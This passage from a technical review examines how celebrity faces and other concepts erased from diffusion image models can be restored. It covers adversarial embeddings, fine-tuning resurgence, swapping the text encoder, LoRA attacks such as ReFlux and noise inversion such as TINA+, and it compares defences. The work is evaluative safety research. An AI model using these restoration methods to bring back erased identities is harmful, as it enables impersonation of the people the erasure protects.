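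TEA's tests on nudity also show why the edit has to cover the whole prompt. When Farashah and colleagues aligned only the words that expressed the concept, one set of adversarial prompts succeeded 28.3% of the time. Aligning every token except the padding reduced this to 1.2%. The narrower edit left traces of the concept in the words that came after it, as also happens with the words after a celebrity's name.

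None of this necessarily applies to faces. A model with nudity erased can pass the test by drawing clothes on almost anyone, but a model with a celebrity erased has to avoid one face while still drawing others, including very similar ones.

### The price in other people's faces

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, erased ten celebrities, one at a time, and checked ten retained people for each. The averages put ordinary and hardened methods side by side:

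| Method | Erased person recognised | Retained people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.04% | 91.60% |
| UCE | 0.40% | 91.44% |
| RECE | 0.12% | 70.88% |
| ESD | 3.88% | 83.88% |
| Receler | 0.08% | 67.44% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.00% | 91.68% |

RECE adds the adversarial loop to UCE, so the two can be compared fairly directly. The loop made almost no difference on ordinary prompts with the erased name, where UCE had already succeeded, but recognition of retained people fell by about 20 percentage points. Receler uses ESD's target, and recognition of retained people was about 16 points lower than with ESD, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

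AdvUnlearn seems to do no harm in this test, but Farashah and colleagues checked 100 retained people and found that AdvUnlearn and DES preserved fewer of them than TEA did for every number of erased people tested. TEA preserved almost everyone when it erased one person, with an Acc_s of 89.7% compared with 89.8% for the unedited model. Acc_s fell to 82.6% when it erased ten.

STEREO is known to make ordinary pictures worse. Xiang and colleagues measured a rise in FID from 14.0 to 18.3 and a fall in CLIP score from 26.6 to 24.6. Nguyen and colleagues found that FID rose by more than half. These scores don't show whether other celebrities remain recognisable, which somebody would most need to know before using STEREO on a long list of names.

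Training against adversarial inputs probably always degrades some of the model's other outputs. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that training against more adversarial prompts covers a larger region around the concept and so distorts more of its neighbours, which for a celebrity are other people. A model that can't draw anything coherent would resist every attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues came close to this when they applied ESD to the text encoder without protecting other prompts. UnlearnDiff recovered nudity in only 3.52% of cases, but FID rose from 16.70 to 59.10.

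Protecting other content can also undo much of the gain in robustness. In tests on the U-Net, adding adversarial prompts to ESD lowered UnlearnDiff's success rate from 73.24% to 43.48% but worsened FID from 18.18 to 26.48. Adding the term for harmless prompts improved FID to 19.88 but raised the attack's success rate to 64.79%. Applying the whole procedure to the text encoder instead gave a better compromise, with an attack success rate of 21.13% and an FID of 19.34. However, the harmless prompts name classes of object, so they don't directly protect other celebrities.

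### Why a failed search is not proof

A defender's failed search does not rule out an input that works, just as the failed prompt searches for Obama did not rule out a prompt that works. Finding an input that works 30% of the time shows that the maximum in the objective is at least 30%, but finding nothing sets no upper limit on it.

Gong, Chen and colleagues ran RECE for up to five rounds to erase nudity. The embeddings found in the first three rounds still produced nudity, but those from the last two did not, so the team stopped after three to avoid damaging the model needlessly. The UnlearnDiff attack still succeeded against the resulting model in 65.49% of cases, compared with 79.58% against UCE.

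It can also be hard to tell when to stop searching. Nguyen and colleagues used STEREO's procedure on five concepts and erased either two or three of the embeddings it found for each. Concept inversion then succeeded in 85.32% of cases with two erased and 3.21% with three. They attribute the drop to three embeddings spanning most of the region that represents a concept, so that any new embedding resembled a combination of the old ones. But these rates are averages over only five concepts, and a person with many film roles and a changing appearance might require erasing more than three embeddings.

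Developers who use a test score to decide how strongly to edit a model face the same problem. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) describes strengthening an edit until a score for how much of the concept remains falls below a threshold. The paper warns of a "false sense of security", since concept inversion may still recover the concept, and recommends including several learned embeddings in the test. This makes the score more informative, but the test still covers only a finite number of embeddings.

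Small samples add statistical uncertainty. If an attack fails on all 50 images, its true success rate could still be nearly 6% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the images are independent. At that rate, someone who generates thousands of images would expect to get the face many times.

Defenders may also not think to search for some inputs that restore a face. Braun and colleagues found that associations planted in a model before erasure could survive it, with up to 82% success for celebrity identities.

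Adversarial training assumes that the attacker changes only the input. AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA leave the U-Net unchanged, so anyone who has downloaded an edited copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 can restore the erased faces by replacing its text encoder with the public original, without searching for an adversarial input. Farashah and colleagues exclude attackers who modify the weights, and leave resistance to further training for future work.

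## How further training restores erased faces

Anyone who downloads an erased model can try to restore a face by fine-tuning the model on photographs of that person. Success shows little about the erasure, because the likeness may have come from the photographs; the same techniques can teach a model the face of a private individual who was never in its training data. The objection that the photographs may have supplied the likeness also applies to concept inversion.

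Most fine-tuning is done for reasons unrelated to erased people, such as getting better portraits or pictures in a particular style. If an erased face returns after training on pictures that don't include that person, the likeness must have survived in the weights. GCD chooses among about 2,300 names, so it is very unlikely to pick the right one by chance. Suriyakumar and colleagues call the return of an erased concept after unrelated training "concept resurgence".

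### Training on ten other celebrities

They erased the benchmark's list of 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, using a separate copy of the model for each. They then fine-tuned each copy for 1,000 steps on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities, including Amy Winehouse, George Takei and Jimmy Carter. The table gives the share of images in which GCD recognised the erased people, averaged over three runs:

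| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |

SDD resembles ESD and trains the model to respond to a name as it responds to an empty caption. SalUn and SHS find the weights that matter most for the concept, then retrain those. EraseDiff treats erasing and preserving as two linked optimisation problems.

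Fine-tuning made the people erased with ESD almost as recognisable as in the unedited model, for which Lu and colleagues measured 96.48% recognition. EraseDiff gives the clearest evidence of restoration, because GCD recognised nobody before fine-tuning and recognised the erased people in more than two thirds of the images afterwards. The results for SDD and SalUn are weaker evidence, since neither had erased the faces well. Results were similar on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where fine-tuning raised recognition from 29.1% to 92.9% for ESD and from 0.2% to 0.4% for UCE.

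Two details of the experiment may have made the faces return more easily. The captions of the fine-tuning pictures used the same five templates as the test prompts, so training on "a portrait of George Takei" could repair the model's response to "a portrait of" any famous name. Prompts with other wording might bring back fewer faces. Suriyakumar and colleagues also don't name the model that generated the pictures. If it was unedited Stable Diffusion, training on its output would tend to pull the edited weights back towards their original values. Neither detail changes the main conclusion, because none of the pictures showed an erased person.

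Short training on little data was enough for some faces to return. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, fine-tuning on 50 pictures raised recognition to 16%. With all 250 pictures but 20 steps, recognition reached 12%, or about 30 of the test's 250 images. More pictures and more steps both increased recognition. Suriyakumar and colleagues ran these tests only on MACE, which had resisted better than most methods. In a separate comparison, they found that erasing more concepts made resurgence clearly worse for ESD but made no noticeable difference for the other six methods.

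Further training affected erased faces differently from other erased concepts. When the researchers erased cars, ships and birds with MACE and then fine-tuned on other objects, recognition of the erased objects fell from 4.5% to 3.3%. With ESD, it rose from 19.2% to 99.0%. The character Iron Man, also erased with ESD, returned in only 10% of images, far less often than the celebrities did. A method that keeps objects or characters erased may therefore fail for faces, and vice versa.

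In fewer than 1% of cases in the object tests, an erased object appeared when the prompt didn't mention it. For example, a prompt for an airplane produced a car. Nobody has checked whether a prompt for one celebrity can produce another whose identity was erased.

### A second test with three people

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, fine-tuned erased models on ten other concepts in turn, with 50 pictures for each. The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model, which rules out the possibility that they simply copied the original model back. The researchers also screened the pictures with a classifier to keep the erased concept out. Each cell below gives the share of images in which a classifier recognised the person, before and after the fine-tuning:

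| Erasure method | Brad Pitt | Angelina Jolie | Lionel Messi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 68% | 92% | 71% |
| ESD | 3% → 54% | 8% → 52% | 8% → 55% |
| Selective Amnesia | 6% → 33% | 34% → 61% | Not tested |
| Ablating Concepts | Not tested | 34% → 44% | 24% → 44% |
| MACE | 4% → 33% | 28% → 32% | 28% → 38% |
| UCE | 4% → 24% | 34% → 36% | 24% → 36% |

As in the first study, faces returned strongly after ESD and less after MACE and UCE. But UCE was less resistant than in that study, with Pitt recognisable in nearly a quarter of images. For Jolie and Messi, the classifier already recognised the celebrity in 24% to 34% of UCE and MACE images before any fine-tuning. Either the erasure had partly failed or the classifier mistook other faces for theirs, so the small increases that followed are hard to interpret.

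George and colleagues count a concept as revived only if the classifier recognises it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score is within 0.02 of the original model's. By this rule, Jolie never counted as revived after Selective Amnesia, even though the classifier recognised her in 61% of images. Recognition rates alone are therefore a better measure of whether a face has returned.

### Why UCE's edits lasted longer

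Suriyakumar and colleagues offer two explanations for why UCE was nearly immune in their test. First, UCE calculates weights that map the name directly to a generic concept. MACE maps only the surrounding words this way and weakens the name itself by fine-tuning, which more fine-tuning may undo. Second, UCE changes only cross-attention, where the link between a celebrity's name and face is concentrated.

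To examine the second explanation, they fine-tuned UCE's models in different ways. LoRA brought back no faces, while training all the weights or only the cross-attention layers brought back very few. In the tests with five and ten erased people, the results differed by about one image. With 100 people, GCD recognised 0.1% of images after training cross-attention alone and 0.3% after training everything, a difference of about five images in 2,500. These numbers are too small to determine which layers matter.

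Where a method edits the model also can't be the whole explanation. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe MACE as changing other parts of the model too, but MACE, which Lu and colleagues developed, edits only the key and value matrices in cross-attention, as UCE does. The faces it erased still returned in 39.1% of images.

Within a single method, however, the choice of layers seems to matter. When Suriyakumar and colleagues erased one celebrity with ESD, the face returned less when they trained only the cross-attention layers than when they trained only the others. Training every layer reduced the return only slightly further. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) found the same difference with Van Gogh's style, which returned after ESD-u but not after ESD-x. They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning changes the same weights as ESD-u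 and so can directly reverse its edits, whereas restoring the link between a particular name and its visual content takes more specific training.

Another possibility is that UCE's models had become worse at drawing people in general. Li and colleagues found that after UCE erased 100 people, only about a fifth of its images of the celebrities it was meant to keep were recognisable. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they concentrated on settings in which the models remained useful, but their main results give recognition rates only for the erased people. Concept inversion also recovered Pitt and Jolie from UCE's models, so a model that resists this kind of training may still retain the erased faces.

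### Is resurgence inevitable?

Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a much simpler model, in which a single matrix $W$ predicts the noise. Its loss at timestep $t$ is

$$L_t(W)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx_t-\epsilon\rVert_2^2,\qquad x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The erased concept corresponds to a set of directions $C$, and $P_C$ is the projection that keeps only the part of a vector in those directions. Erasure means that $P_CW=0$, so the model predicts no noise in $C$ at all. $S$ is the set of directions that the gradients of the fine-tuning data span, with projection $P_S$. The main result is a lower limit on the part of the gradient that falls in the erased directions:

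$$\lVert P_C\nabla_W L_t\rVert_F\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_SP_CP_S)$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, which is meant to measure the overlap between $S$ and $C$. If $\gamma$ is positive, fine-tuning must change the weights in the erased directions. The researchers conclude that any overlap between the two sets of directions makes some resurgence inevitable.

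The bound does not support that conclusion. Suppose the erased concept is the direction $(1,0,0)$ and the fine-tuning gradients all lie along $(0.8,0.6,0)$. If we count only the eigenvalues that belong to directions in $S$, then $\gamma=0.8^2=0.64$. With $\bar\alpha_t=0.75$, the gradient in the erased direction must be at least $2\times0.5\times0.8=0.8$.

Adding pictures whose gradients lie along $(0,0,1)$, a direction unrelated to the erased concept, leaves the old overlap in place but gives $S$ two directions, with eigenvalues 0.64 and 0. Because the smaller eigenvalue is 0, the bound guarantees only that the gradient's size is at least zero, which is true of any gradient. Fine-tuning on ten people in varied scenes would almost certainly include such an unrelated direction. Taken literally, the formula counts all three dimensions, so $\gamma$ is already zero in the first case.

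The gradient in this model is simple enough to calculate exactly:

$$\nabla_WL_t=2\bigl(W\Sigma_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,I\bigr)$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the average of $x_tx_t^\top$. After erasure, $P_CW=0$, which leaves

$$P_C\nabla_WL_t=-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,P_C$$

This is never zero while the picture contains noise, and it doesn't depend on $S$. The noise has a component in every direction, so a model that predicts none in $C$ makes errors there on every picture. Any further training will therefore change the weights in the erased directions, whether or not the concepts overlap.

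But changing those weights doesn't necessarily bring the concept back. If the fine-tuning pictures have no content in the direction $C$, the best weight there is $1/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, or 2 in the example. With this weight, the model removes everything in that direction as noise. Training to convergence on such pictures would therefore make the model worse at drawing the concept.

A second bound concerns how far the weights move. A step in the erased directions can be larger if the fine-tuning pictures vary little in those directions, because the loss then curves less and a small gradient can produce a large change. This bound also contains $\gamma$, so it is also zero in the cases above.

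The experiments are much stronger evidence than the theory, which Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge may not carry over to nonlinear networks. The experiments don't suggest that erased concepts inevitably return, either. Objects erased with MACE did not return, and celebrities erased with UCE hardly did.

### Weights that stay close to the original

A less formal explanation fits the experiments better. Before erasure, the weights are near a local optimum, a point from which small changes only increase the training loss. In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning methods push the weights away from this optimum without bringing them to another. The part of the loss that protects other concepts also keeps the weights close to where they started. When somebody resumes ordinary training, the weights can move back,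 and the erased concept returns.

Researchers tested erased models by retraining them on pictures without the erased concept. This deliberate attack doesn't require knowing what the developer erased. In a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapted to artistic styles, a classifier recognised none of the Van Gogh images after 1,000 steps of erasure with ESD, and all of them after the attack. Erasing for 5,000 steps reduced the attack's success only to 91%. With SalUn, the same increase in erasure training reduced it from 78% to 9%, as one would expect if longer training had moved the weights further towards a new optimum.

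The pictures for this attack came from the unedited model, so they may have helped move the weights back toward their original values. Yuan and colleagues didn't test faces, and they excluded UCE. A direct test would measure how far each method moves the weights and compare that distance with how many faces return.

Image classifiers may have a related weakness. *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, which examines models' internal representations after unlearning, attributes much of the apparent success of erasure to a mismatch between a network's last layer and the features it receives. The features can remain, which would explain why simple fine-tuning can make them usable again.

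### Retraining on purpose

Deliberate attacks can recover more, but what they prove depends on where the likeness comes from. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested two attacks on ten objects and five artists' styles. Both require access to the model's weights. The first uses DreamBooth, a common personalisation technique that fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of a subject to tie that subject to a rare word. The second reverses ESD by training the model to strengthen the effect of the concept's name on its predictions.

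The object results show the average share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased object:

| Erasure method | Before any attack | DreamBooth | Reversed ESD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.48% | 46.98% | 76.68% |
| UCE | 11.24% | 58.25% | 48.80% |

The figure for the unedited model was 74.88%. UCE therefore resists unrelated fine-tuning much better than it resists training aimed at the erased concept. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between objects. After UCE, DreamBooth raised recognition of chain saws from 0% to 98.5% but lowered recognition of golf balls from 68.5% to 15%.

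Each attack took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. Liu and Zhang tested no faces. They timed the attacks on an erased object, the cassette player, which even the unedited model drew recognisably in only 6.75% of images. The timing shows how little computation the procedure needs, but not how long a recognisable object takes to return.

These studies conclude that erasure leaves a concept's representations largely intact. Restoring a face with DreamBooth is weak evidence of this because the attacker supplies pictures of the person. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an ESD model on generated pictures in Van Gogh's style. The style returned quickly, and they judged this essentially equivalent to fine-tuning an ordinary model. If an erased model learns a celebrity's face no faster than a stranger's, the attack reveals nothing about what the model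 kept. None of these studies makes that comparison.

The reversed version of ESD needs no pictures, but its formula seems to take the training target from the unedited model. If so, the attack copies the concept from that model and again reveals little about the erased one.

Liu and Zhang point out a more general conflict they call the "personalization–erasure paradox". Developers want users to be able to teach a model new subjects, but a model that can learn any new face can also relearn an erased one.

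### Celebrities restored in FLUX

*Erased, But Not Forgotten* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports the main test of deliberate fine-tuning on celebrities. Braun and colleagues wrote a different paper with a similar title. Jiang, Fan and colleagues attacked FLUX, which processes text and image features in the same attention layers rather than using separate cross-attention layers. Even so, they found that erasure methods on FLUX mostly work by reducing attention from image features to the erased words.

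Their attack, ReFlux, requires access to the weights and trains a small LoRA to raise that attention again. Simply maximising it ruins the images, because the attention concentrates on a few words and the weights grow without limit. They therefore penalise extreme values. They also train the LoRA to strengthen what the name adds to the model's prediction, as in Liu and Zhang's second attack, and to keep the rest of the picture close to what the model would otherwise draw.

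EraseAnything, an erasure method designed for FLUX, was used to erase 50 celebrities. After the full attack, a classifier recognised the erased people in 92.4% of images and 50 others in 91.7%. Strengthening the name's effect alone brought recognition of the erased people to 67.1%, and adding the attention goal raised it to 88.4%.

The attack reached 88.4% without the goal that preserves the rest of the picture, the only one of the three that explicitly uses reference images. If the other two goals relied only on the erased model, most of the likeness must have come from its weights, which would suggest that the faces were still in the model. But the description is unclear about whether the erased or the unedited FLUX supplied the predictions that the attack strengthens.

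The size of the effect is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the erased celebrities were recognized before the attack, so the 92.4% has no baseline. Instead of using GCD, they trained their own classifier on generated pictures of the 100 names. Those pictures came from fixed prompts, so the classifier may have learned typical clothing or backgrounds as well as faces. The 50 erased names include Isaac Newton and William Shakespeare, who may be as recognizable in generated pictures by their wigs and collars as by their faces.

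There is no comparable result for UCE, which was excluded because it badly distorted FLUX's images. UCE's edits were relatively stable in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but that may be of little use in FLUX, at least with the version tested.

### Making relearning harder

A defence against retraining does little if the unedited weights are public, as they are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because an attacker can use those instead. It could still help a developer who releases only a protected version, or users who might otherwise restore a face by accident.

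Aladawi and colleagues add a short round of training after erasure, which they call projected gradient unlearning. They choose concepts that look like the erased one, record what each layer of the network receives when the model draws them, and find the main directions of those inputs. If $P$ projects onto these directions and $G$ is the gradient for the layer's weights, the update uses

$$G'=G-GP$$

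If an input $r$ lies in the protected directions, then $Pr=r$, so $G'r=0$ and the update doesn't change the layer's output for $r$. For models erased with ESD, the extra round continues ESD's training under this restriction.

In their tests with ESD-u, the defence lowered the highest recognition rate for Van Gogh's style during fine-tuning from 71.4% to 28.6%, just below the 30% threshold for revival. Golf balls still returned, though later than before, and with ESD-x the defence didn't delay them at all. The procedure takes about six minutes. An earlier defence, Meta-Unlearning, takes about two hours because it simulates future fine-tuning and trains related concepts to break down if somebody tries it.

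The projection restricts only the defender's updates. A later user can change the weights in any direction, so it can't guarantee that fine-tuning won't undo the erasure, as Aladawi and colleagues claim it does. Some of the benefit may come from more erasure training, which also made relearning harder in tests by Yuan and colleagues. For golf balls, protecting objects that look similar, such as pearls and eggs, worked better than protecting other sports balls. The equivalent for a celebrity would be protecting people with similar faces, but nobody has tried this.

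Another approach, called immunisation, tries to find weights from which fine-tuning on the unwanted concept fails. IMMA simulates such fine-tuning and then adjusts the model to make it less successful. GIFT, the method of Abdalla and colleagues, alternates between two kinds of update. One trains the model on harmless pictures. The other makes its predictions worse for pictures of the unwanted concept and pushes its internal responses to them towards random noise, so that less information remains for later training to recover.

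When Abdalla and colleagues fine-tuned the protected models on generated pictures in Van Gogh's style, IMMA's model produced only noise, but IMMA had also damaged unrelated concepts. GIFT preserved those concepts better and blocked the style for about 600 steps, compared with fewer than 100 for ESD. After that, GIFT's model produced near copies of the training pictures but could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. This is a partial success for a style, but it would be closer to a failure for a face, because a near copy of a photograph still shows the person.

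Yuan and colleagues instead try to give the weights a new optimum. Their method, DiMUM, trains the model in the ordinary way to produce specific other pictures when a prompt names the erased concept. After 2,000 steps of erasure, their retraining attack restored Van Gogh's style in 2% of images after DiMUM and 98% after ESD. In a small model that generates ten classes of object, the attack restored cars in at most 3.2% of images after DiMUM and 37.3% after SalUn. But the attack uses no pictures of the erased concept, so the results don't show how well DiMUM would withstand an attacker who has them.

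None of these three groups tested a person's identity. The closest evidence for DiMUM's approach comes from Selective Amnesia, which also trains the model on replacement pictures. When George and colleagues trained a model further after this kind of erasure, recognition of Pitt rose from 6% to 33% and of Jolie from 34% to 61%. However, Selective Amnesia also penalises changes to important weights, and if Yuan and colleagues are right, that penalty would make the old faces easier to restore.

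## When the face comes from an image, not a name

Erasing a name changes how a model responds to words, but the picture also depends on the noise from which generation starts. With a deterministic sampler, which adds no further randomness, the prompt and the starting noise together determine the image. Most users start from random noise, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can choose the noise and leave the prompt empty, so the edited model never receives the erased name.

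### From a picture back to noise

Image inversion looks for starting noise that leads to a particular picture. Image editing software often uses it as a first step. With DDIM, a common deterministic sampler, neighbouring steps obey

$$z_t=a_t\,z_{t-1}+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

where $z_t$ is the noisier latent, $z_{t-1}$ is the slightly cleaner one, $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are preset numbers. Generation goes from $z_t$ to $z_{t-1}$. Inversion starts from a photograph's latent and goes the other way, but the formula then needs the network's prediction for $z_t$, which is still unknown. The usual shortcut is to use the prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead.

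Suppose each latent is a single number, with $z_{t-1}=1$, $a_t=0.9$ and $b_t=0.4$, and the network always predicts half its input. The shortcut gives $0.9+0.4\times0.5=1.1$. The exact answer is 1.125, because half of 1.125 is 0.5625 and $0.9+0.4\times0.5625=1.125$. Such errors build up over dozens of steps. According to *TINA+*, so much detail is lost with an empty prompt that the shortcut can't faithfully reproduce the subject even in the unedited model. Naming the person in the prompt doesn't help with an erased model, because the edit then interferes. The paper's attack, also called TINA+, keeps the prompt empty and adjusts each $z_t$ until both sides of the formula agree. It needs the erased model's weights and a picture of the person.

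The researchers tested the attack on three celebrities, with 50 pictures of each. GCD had to name the right person in the redrawn picture. The table compares the attack with the best of five attacks that search for prompts:

| Person | ESD, best prompt attack | ESD, TINA+ | STEREO, best prompt attack | STEREO, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 98% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
| Elon Musk | 100% | 98% | 0% | 46% |
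| Adam Lambert | 92% | 94% | 0% | 64% |

Against ESD, starting from an image has no advantage. It matters against STEREO, whose training covers adversarial embeddings but not adversarial noise.

The output nearly copies the picture the attacker supplied, including its composition. This makes it less useful to an impersonator than concept inversion, which yields an embedding that can be used to generate the person in new scenes. Editing the redrawn picture, for example to put the person somewhere else, would be more dangerous, but the experiments on celebrities tested only reproduction.

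### What a network with random weights can redraw

*TINA+* also reports an experiment that undermines much of the evidence from image inversion, including evidence from the attack's own first version. The researchers replaced the trained U-Net with one whose weights were random, so it had learned nothing about Taylor Swift or anything else. They then inverted the same 50 pictures of her:

| Inversion method | Swift recognised |
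|---|---|
| Usual shortcut | 86% |
| Corrected steps (the first version of the attack) | 88% |
| Corrected steps, starting from a slightly noised picture | 60% |
| Full TINA+ | 0% |

An even simpler example is a network that always predicts zero noise, so the formula becomes $z_t=a_tz_{t-1}$. Inversion then only shrinks the photograph's latent, and generation enlarges it again. If the signal that survives at the last step is $\bar\alpha_T=0.01$, the "noise" is a copy of that latent with every number reduced to a tenth. The network therefore returns the photograph perfectly even though it can't draw anything.

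The full version of TINA+ penalises paths of this kind. A latent with $D$ numbers that has gone through the normal noising process should have an expected sum of squares of

$$m_t=\bar\alpha_t\lVert z_0\rVert^2+(1-\bar\alpha_t)D$$

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, $D$ is 16,384. If the clean latent's sum of squares is 10,000 and $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, the expected sum of squares is about 16,320, but the shrunken copy's is only 100. TINA+ penalizes sums far below the expected value, and with this penalty the random network no longer reproduced Swift.

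The penalty rules out one way to hide a photograph in the starting noise, but it checks only the overall size of the numbers. The noise has as many numbers as the photograph's latent, so it could still carry a face in some other form. A random network is also an easy control to pass. As with concept inversion, a harder control would use faces that the model never saw in training. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated all the target pictures in the celebrity test, so they show only people whom that model could already draw. Neither this paper nor the other studies of image inversion discussed here include a test with faces unseen in training.

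The differences between the three celebrities are also hard to interpret. STEREO may have removed more of Musk's likeness than of Swift's, or erasing him may have done more damage to the model overall. Inverting pictures of retained people in the same edited models would help distinguish these explanations.

The paper offers further evidence that the erased concepts survive. When generation started from noise that leads to pictures of four erased objects, the activity inside the U-Net formed a separate cluster for each object. But each object had its own edited model, so the clusters may partly reflect differences between the four models. They might also form simply because the models were generating four different kinds of picture.

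In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether the recovered starting noise looks like something the model might receive by chance. They inverted pictures of nudity, Van Gogh's style and four objects in models edited with nine erasure methods. They then measured how far the recovered noise was from ordinary random noise and compared this with the distance for unrelated everyday photographs. A ratio of 1 means the erased concept's noise is as ordinary as that of the unrelated photographs. The highest ratio, 2.49, was for parachutes erased with ESD, and many methods scored about the same as the unedited model.

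They conclude that the models had not forgotten the concepts. But they count anything a model can generate as memory, whether it comes from training pictures or from generalisation, so even a stranger's face would count. Their comparison also shows that inversion works on ordinary photographs of all kinds, which is a reason not to infer much from its success with one erased concept.

Rusanovsky and colleagues also cut a photograph of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and inverted the scrambled image in a model with churches erased. When they put the squares of the redrawn picture back in order, its CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original's, although a classifier no longer recognised a church. The copy was poor and the starting noise less likely, so inversion doesn't reproduce all images equally well. But it partly reproduced an image unlike almost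 anything in the training data.

These experiments show that an erased model can redraw a supplied face. They don't establish that the model had stored that person's likeness.

### Objects in M-ErasureBench

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, compared inputs based on images with ordinary prompts. They erased ten classes of object, including airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. No class involved a person's identity. The table shows how often an object detector found the erased object:

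| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the object's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Noise found with the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Noise found with the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

Receler's adversarial training helped against learned embeddings but not against noise found with the erased model. UCE did worst in the last row, probably because it edits only the key and value matrices. With an empty prompt, a model edited with UCE may behave almost exactly like the original, so noise found with one also works in the other.

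Noise found with the erased model worked less often when the prompt named the erased object, because the edit then had the name to act on. It still worked in more than half of cases.

The usual shortcut for inversion, which Weng and colleagues used, also brought Swift's face back from a random network. Their high rates are therefore good evidence that these edits don't block image inputs, but weak evidence that the models still store the objects. Objects may also be easier to recover than identities, since a detector can recognise an airplane from a rough shape.

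Their defence, IRECE, uses attention maps to find the part of the unfinished picture that corresponds to the erased object and replaces that part with fresh noise. This reduced the rates in the fourth row to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. Like the later stages of NLCE, IRECE runs during generation, so users with their own copy of the model can switch it off.

### Steering away from a concept or making it unlikely

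Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, a different group from the developers of MACE, describe two ways in which erasure might work. In "guidance-based avoidance", the edit disrupts how a prompt guides the model, so the name no longer leads to the concept. In "destruction-based removal", the edit makes pictures of the concept less likely even without a prompt. Bayes' rule separates the two:

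$$P(x\mid c)\propto P(x)\,P(c\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a picture of a person and $c$ is their name. Avoidance mainly changes the second factor, which links the picture to the name, and leaves $P(x)$ alone, so another input can still produce the person's face. Removal lowers $P(x)$, so the face should become less likely under any input.

They tested ten objects, including churches and golf balls, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol, but no people. Besides searching for prompts and embeddings, they used several other probes:

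- In the inpainting probe, they hid part of a picture of the erased concept and had the edited model fill it in.
- In the completion probe, the original model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model did the rest.
- In the noise probe, they kept the ordinary prompt but added extra random noise after each step, which lets generation drift away from its usual path.
- The version presented at the NeurIPS conference adds a classifier that recognises the concept in unfinished pictures and steers generation towards it.
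- They also increased the strength of the erasure gradually and watched what the model drew instead of the concept.

The main results show the share of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Name only | Learned embedding | Extra noise | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
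|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 30.7% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 27.7% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 13.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vectors | 2.2% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

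Gradient ascent trains the model to predict noise badly for pictures of the concept. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

Of these probes, extra noise gives the clearest evidence of what a model retains, because it supplies no picture or specially fitted embedding. A recovered church must therefore come from the weights. After erasure with ESD-u, extra noise raised recognition from 1.0% to 27.7%. This comparison somewhat favors the probe, because the researchers ran it several times and kept the image closest to the concept. But ordinary samplers that add random noise also restored the concepts in 13% to 20% of images for ESD and UCE, so a low score with a deterministic sampler can overstate how well erasure works.

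Lu, Kriplani and colleagues also sketch a proof that adding noise gives the erased concept a nonzero probability. They assume that the model retains traces of the concept, which is what the experiments are meant to test. A nonzero probability also means little on its own, since Gaussian noise can in principle produce any latent.

Completion is less informative because the original model has already started the picture. The inpainting results are even harder to interpret because the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part that was not hidden. It recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the filled-in pictures across all methods, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model.

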